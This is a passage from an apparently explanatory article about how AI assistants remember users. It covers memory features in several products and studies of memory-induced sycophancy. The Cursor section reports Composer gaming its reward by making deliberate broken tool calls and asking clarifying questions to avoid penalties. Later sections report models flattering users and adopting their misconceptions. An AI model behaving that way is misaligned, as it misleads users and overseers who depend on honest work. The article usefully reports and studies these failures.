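| Gemini | Saved instructions, past chats and connected Google apps | When the user adds an instruction or new data arrives | Saved instructions, chats and the list of connected apps |
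| OpenClaw | Text files in the agent's workspace | During work and in a scheduled background run | Every file |

ChatGPT's memory is the hardest of the four to inspect. OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out things ChatGPT remembers, and that the list of sources under a response may be incomplete. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it and any other copies, such as in a file. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. If the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may also train on a personal account's chats and remembered information, but that training changes the model all users share.

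ChatGPT followed users' preferences 55.3% of the time in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The newer version still failed to follow them more than a quarter of the time, which fits the experiments in which agents stored preferences but didn't act on them.

Claude used to summarize a user's chats once a day. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it has saved topics while the user is still chatting, so a complaint about bullet points can take effect in the next conversation even if that starts a minute later. One drawback is that deleting a chat no longer removes what Claude learned from it, so the user has to delete the memory separately.

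By default, Claude doesn't save anything about health, religion, politics or similar subjects. This protects privacy, but it also means Claude won't save a peanut allergy mentioned in an email to its topic files unless the user has turned on a setting for sensitive topics. Anthropic gives the example of a user who might turn it on so that Claude remembers a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes.

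Gemini users can save instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Gemini also learns from past chats, a feature that is on by default in Europe according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Woodward announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (January 2026) that users in the United States could also connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. A person's emails and photos can far exceed the context window, so Google selects and condenses the parts that seem relevant, a step that Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls context packing. Like any other retrieval system, Gemini can therefore miss a relevant fact. Google explains that deleting a fact takes two steps, disconnecting the app and deleting the chat, because the fact may otherwise survive in an old chat or be found again in the app.

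OpenClaw keeps everything it remembers in files that the user can open, and its developers state that "there is no hidden state". (MetaClaw and OpenClaw-RL, which train weights, are separate projects built around it.) Preferences go into a file called USER.md as direct instructions, and the agent should replace an instruction when the preference changes, so that old and new preferences don't accumulate as they can in the latest Mem0. Other facts start in daily notes. A background process called dreaming later copies only the facts that the agent has recalled often enough, and for varied enough requests, into the long-term file that loads at the start of each session. A fact that matters twice a year may never be copied, but the agent can still find it by searching the daily notes. The developers also warn that memory doesn't enforce anything, and they recommend approval settings and sandboxes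 for hard limits, much as Anthropic recommends hooks.

### Cursor trains one model on everyone's reactions

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, updates its model's weights while people use it, but all users share the same updated model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer, its coding model. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no serious decline, the new version replaces the old one. A full cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

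In a live comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points, how many users took part, or how large the margins of error are. If the changes are relative, 100 dissatisfied messages became about 97. That is a small gain for one user, but it may matter a lot across all of Cursor's users.

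This evidence comes from real people at work, which is very rare in experiments on personalization. Jackson and colleagues found the signal so noisy that training needs large batches, even when all the data come from the model's current version. This suggests the same process wouldn't work for one person. One developer's dislike of long comments would hardly affect an update unless many others shared it. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations or kinds of work, but it doesn't mention versions for individuals.

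Composer also learned to earn rewards without helping users. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Questions helped the agent avoid mistakes in the PAHF experiments, but a model trained on users' reactions can evidently learn to ask them just to avoid a penalty.

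### When approval becomes the reward

The best-known failure of training on user approval also involved a shared model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had helped weaken the training signal that kept such behaviour in check.

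Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts don't warrant. The GPT-4o update gave everyone the same weights, so it wasn't personal adaptation. Most users were presumably just rating answers they liked, rather than doing the deliberate steering that Kleine Buening and colleagues warn about. An adapter trained on one person's approval could become sycophantic in the same way, and no other users' ratings would counterbalance it. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code is probably harder to improve by flattery.

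Models can agree too readily even without memory. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% to 79.9% of the time. Many of those views concerned philosophy or politics, where agreement isn't necessarily an error. For a personal agent, the question is how much knowing the user worsens this tendency to agree.

### Thirty-eight students and ten quarrels

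Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this effect using real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. They averaged 90 requests each, and a typical history was about 34,000 tokens long.

The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday quarrels, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of 300 sampled responses.

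Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With full history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
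| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about three quarters of its responses, up from under a third. The profile contained less information than the full history, so how much the model knew about the user can't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the prompt, which included an instruction to personalize the response with the profile but not with the history. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of condensing a history from the effect of telling a model to use it.

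Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the real history added the same amount. Llama's results are less reliable than the others because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

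In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Having the history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer a student's views, its explanations moved towards them, by a quarter to half a point compared with students whose views it couldn't infer. Because the students themselves were the judges, this is the stronger evidence that a model adapts content as well as manner. A policy explanation that suits a conservative reader isn't false, though, so people can disagree about whether this adaptation is a fault.

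Jain and colleagues used real conversations, but the quarrels weren't the students' own. They also built the memory profiles with a simple method from earlier research because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products directly.

### How a correction disappears from memory

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with newer models. Their users were simulated. In each conversation the user expressed a plausible misconception, and the model later had to answer a multiple-choice question that it concerned. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the answer the user's misconception implied. No judge was needed. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

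| What the model was given | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The effect was small on science and medicine questions but so large on moral questions that GPT-5.2 with Mem0 was right only 55.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed even more, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The moral questions came from stories on which crowd workers had largely agreed, and the simulated user had stated a norm that would excuse the wrong choice. A model may well treat such a norm in its notes as the standard this user wants applied, which is a more understandable mistake than changing its answer to a chemistry question.

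The main cause seems to be what the memory systems leave out. Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to one or two notes, about 47 tokens in all, taken mostly from the user's side, so any objection the assistant had made to the misconception was lost. Making the assistant more critical during the conversation hardly changed the rate with Mem0 (42.1%, compared with 43.7% with a supportive assistant), but lowered it from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps some of the assistant's statements. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, because the user's side now included the retraction.

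Bensal and colleagues then tried three changes to Mem0, and checked with a separate multiple-choice test that it could still recall facts from long conversations:

| Change | Sycophancy on moral questions | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store a prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

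The summary worked best, though it still led to about twice as much sycophancy as the full conversation. It was roughly as short as the extracted notes, so the notes' brevity wasn't the problem. The researchers don't recommend the summary as it stands, because it has no way to reconcile new statements with old ones. When the assistant's messages were included, Mem0 often recorded the assistant's correction as a second, conflicting belief held by the user. The experiments date from March 2026, and the version of Mem0 released in April may do better on this test because it no longer favours the user's statements over the agent's.

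*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same general effect. Placing a single false memory before a factual question, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, lowered accuracy in all three models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. In the main test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered only 30.6% of such questions correctly even with the full dialogue, compared with 49.1% without it. Keeping the whole conversation may protect only stronger models, or may help only when the assistant had objected during the conversation.

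*PersistBench* (2026) switched off the memories for five models and found much less sycophancy, but the judge still failed about 30% of responses. The judge could see the stored beliefs whether memory was on or off, so it may have counted some responses that matched them by chance as sycophantic.

### Personal style with the same judgement

In principle, an agent can give each user a different tone and format but the same facts. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested whether models do this. They gave nine models a randomly generated description of the user, with traits such as age, education and personality, and no instruction about how to use it. GPT-4o-mini then compared each response with one written without the description. If the description made no difference, the personalized response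 would win 50% of comparisons.

| Personalized response rated higher on | Reddit quarrels | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Hedging | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 50.9% | 26.8% |

On the quarrels, the models became warmer and more tentative but didn't shift blame away from the user. When giving personal advice, they questioned the user's view of the problem more often. On factual questions, too, the description didn't consistently increase sycophancy. Models gave in because the user challenged them, regardless of who the user was.

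The results differed in debates, where the models first argued for a position and the user then agreed or disagreed. When the model had a description of the user, its reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. In the one model tested further, facts such as age and education were enough to cause this, while neutral text had no effect. Over ten rounds of argument, that model didn't abandon its position more often when given only a description, but it gave way significantly more when the other side argued from personal experience. Some of those arguments may simply have been more persuasive.

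Jain and colleagues used quarrels from the same forum and found large increases in sycophancy, while Kelley and Riedl found none. The two studies used different models, measures and personal information. Jain and colleagues supplied profiles of real people with an instruction to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl supplied random traits with no instruction. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, the notes held the user's mistaken belief about the question being asked. These results suggest that the risk of sycophancy comes mostly from storing the user's opinions and from telling the model to use them, and much less from storing facts about who the user is.

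If that is right, a note such as "short answers in prose, no bullet points" should be fairly safe, because it contains nothing for the model to agree with. But none of these three studies tested a memory that held only style preferences. Even a style preference can affect substance. In one MemSyco-Bench task, for example, an agent shouldn't leave required details out of a team report just because the user likes concise writing.

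Some researchers try to make the model itself keep personal information separate from factual answers. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that simulated learners picked up less accurate knowledge from a personalized model than from an ordinary one. Its method uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether personal information is distorting a factual answer, and corrects the answer as the model writes it. *PersonaDual* (2026) has the model decide for each request whether to use personal information.

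Jain and colleagues suggest detecting sycophancy by comparing a response with one produced without context, a simpler check that users can make themselves. Gemini can regenerate a response without personalization, and ChatGPT offers temporary chats that ignore the user's memories. Someone who has asked whether they were wrong in an argument can ask again in a temporary chat and see whether the answer changes.
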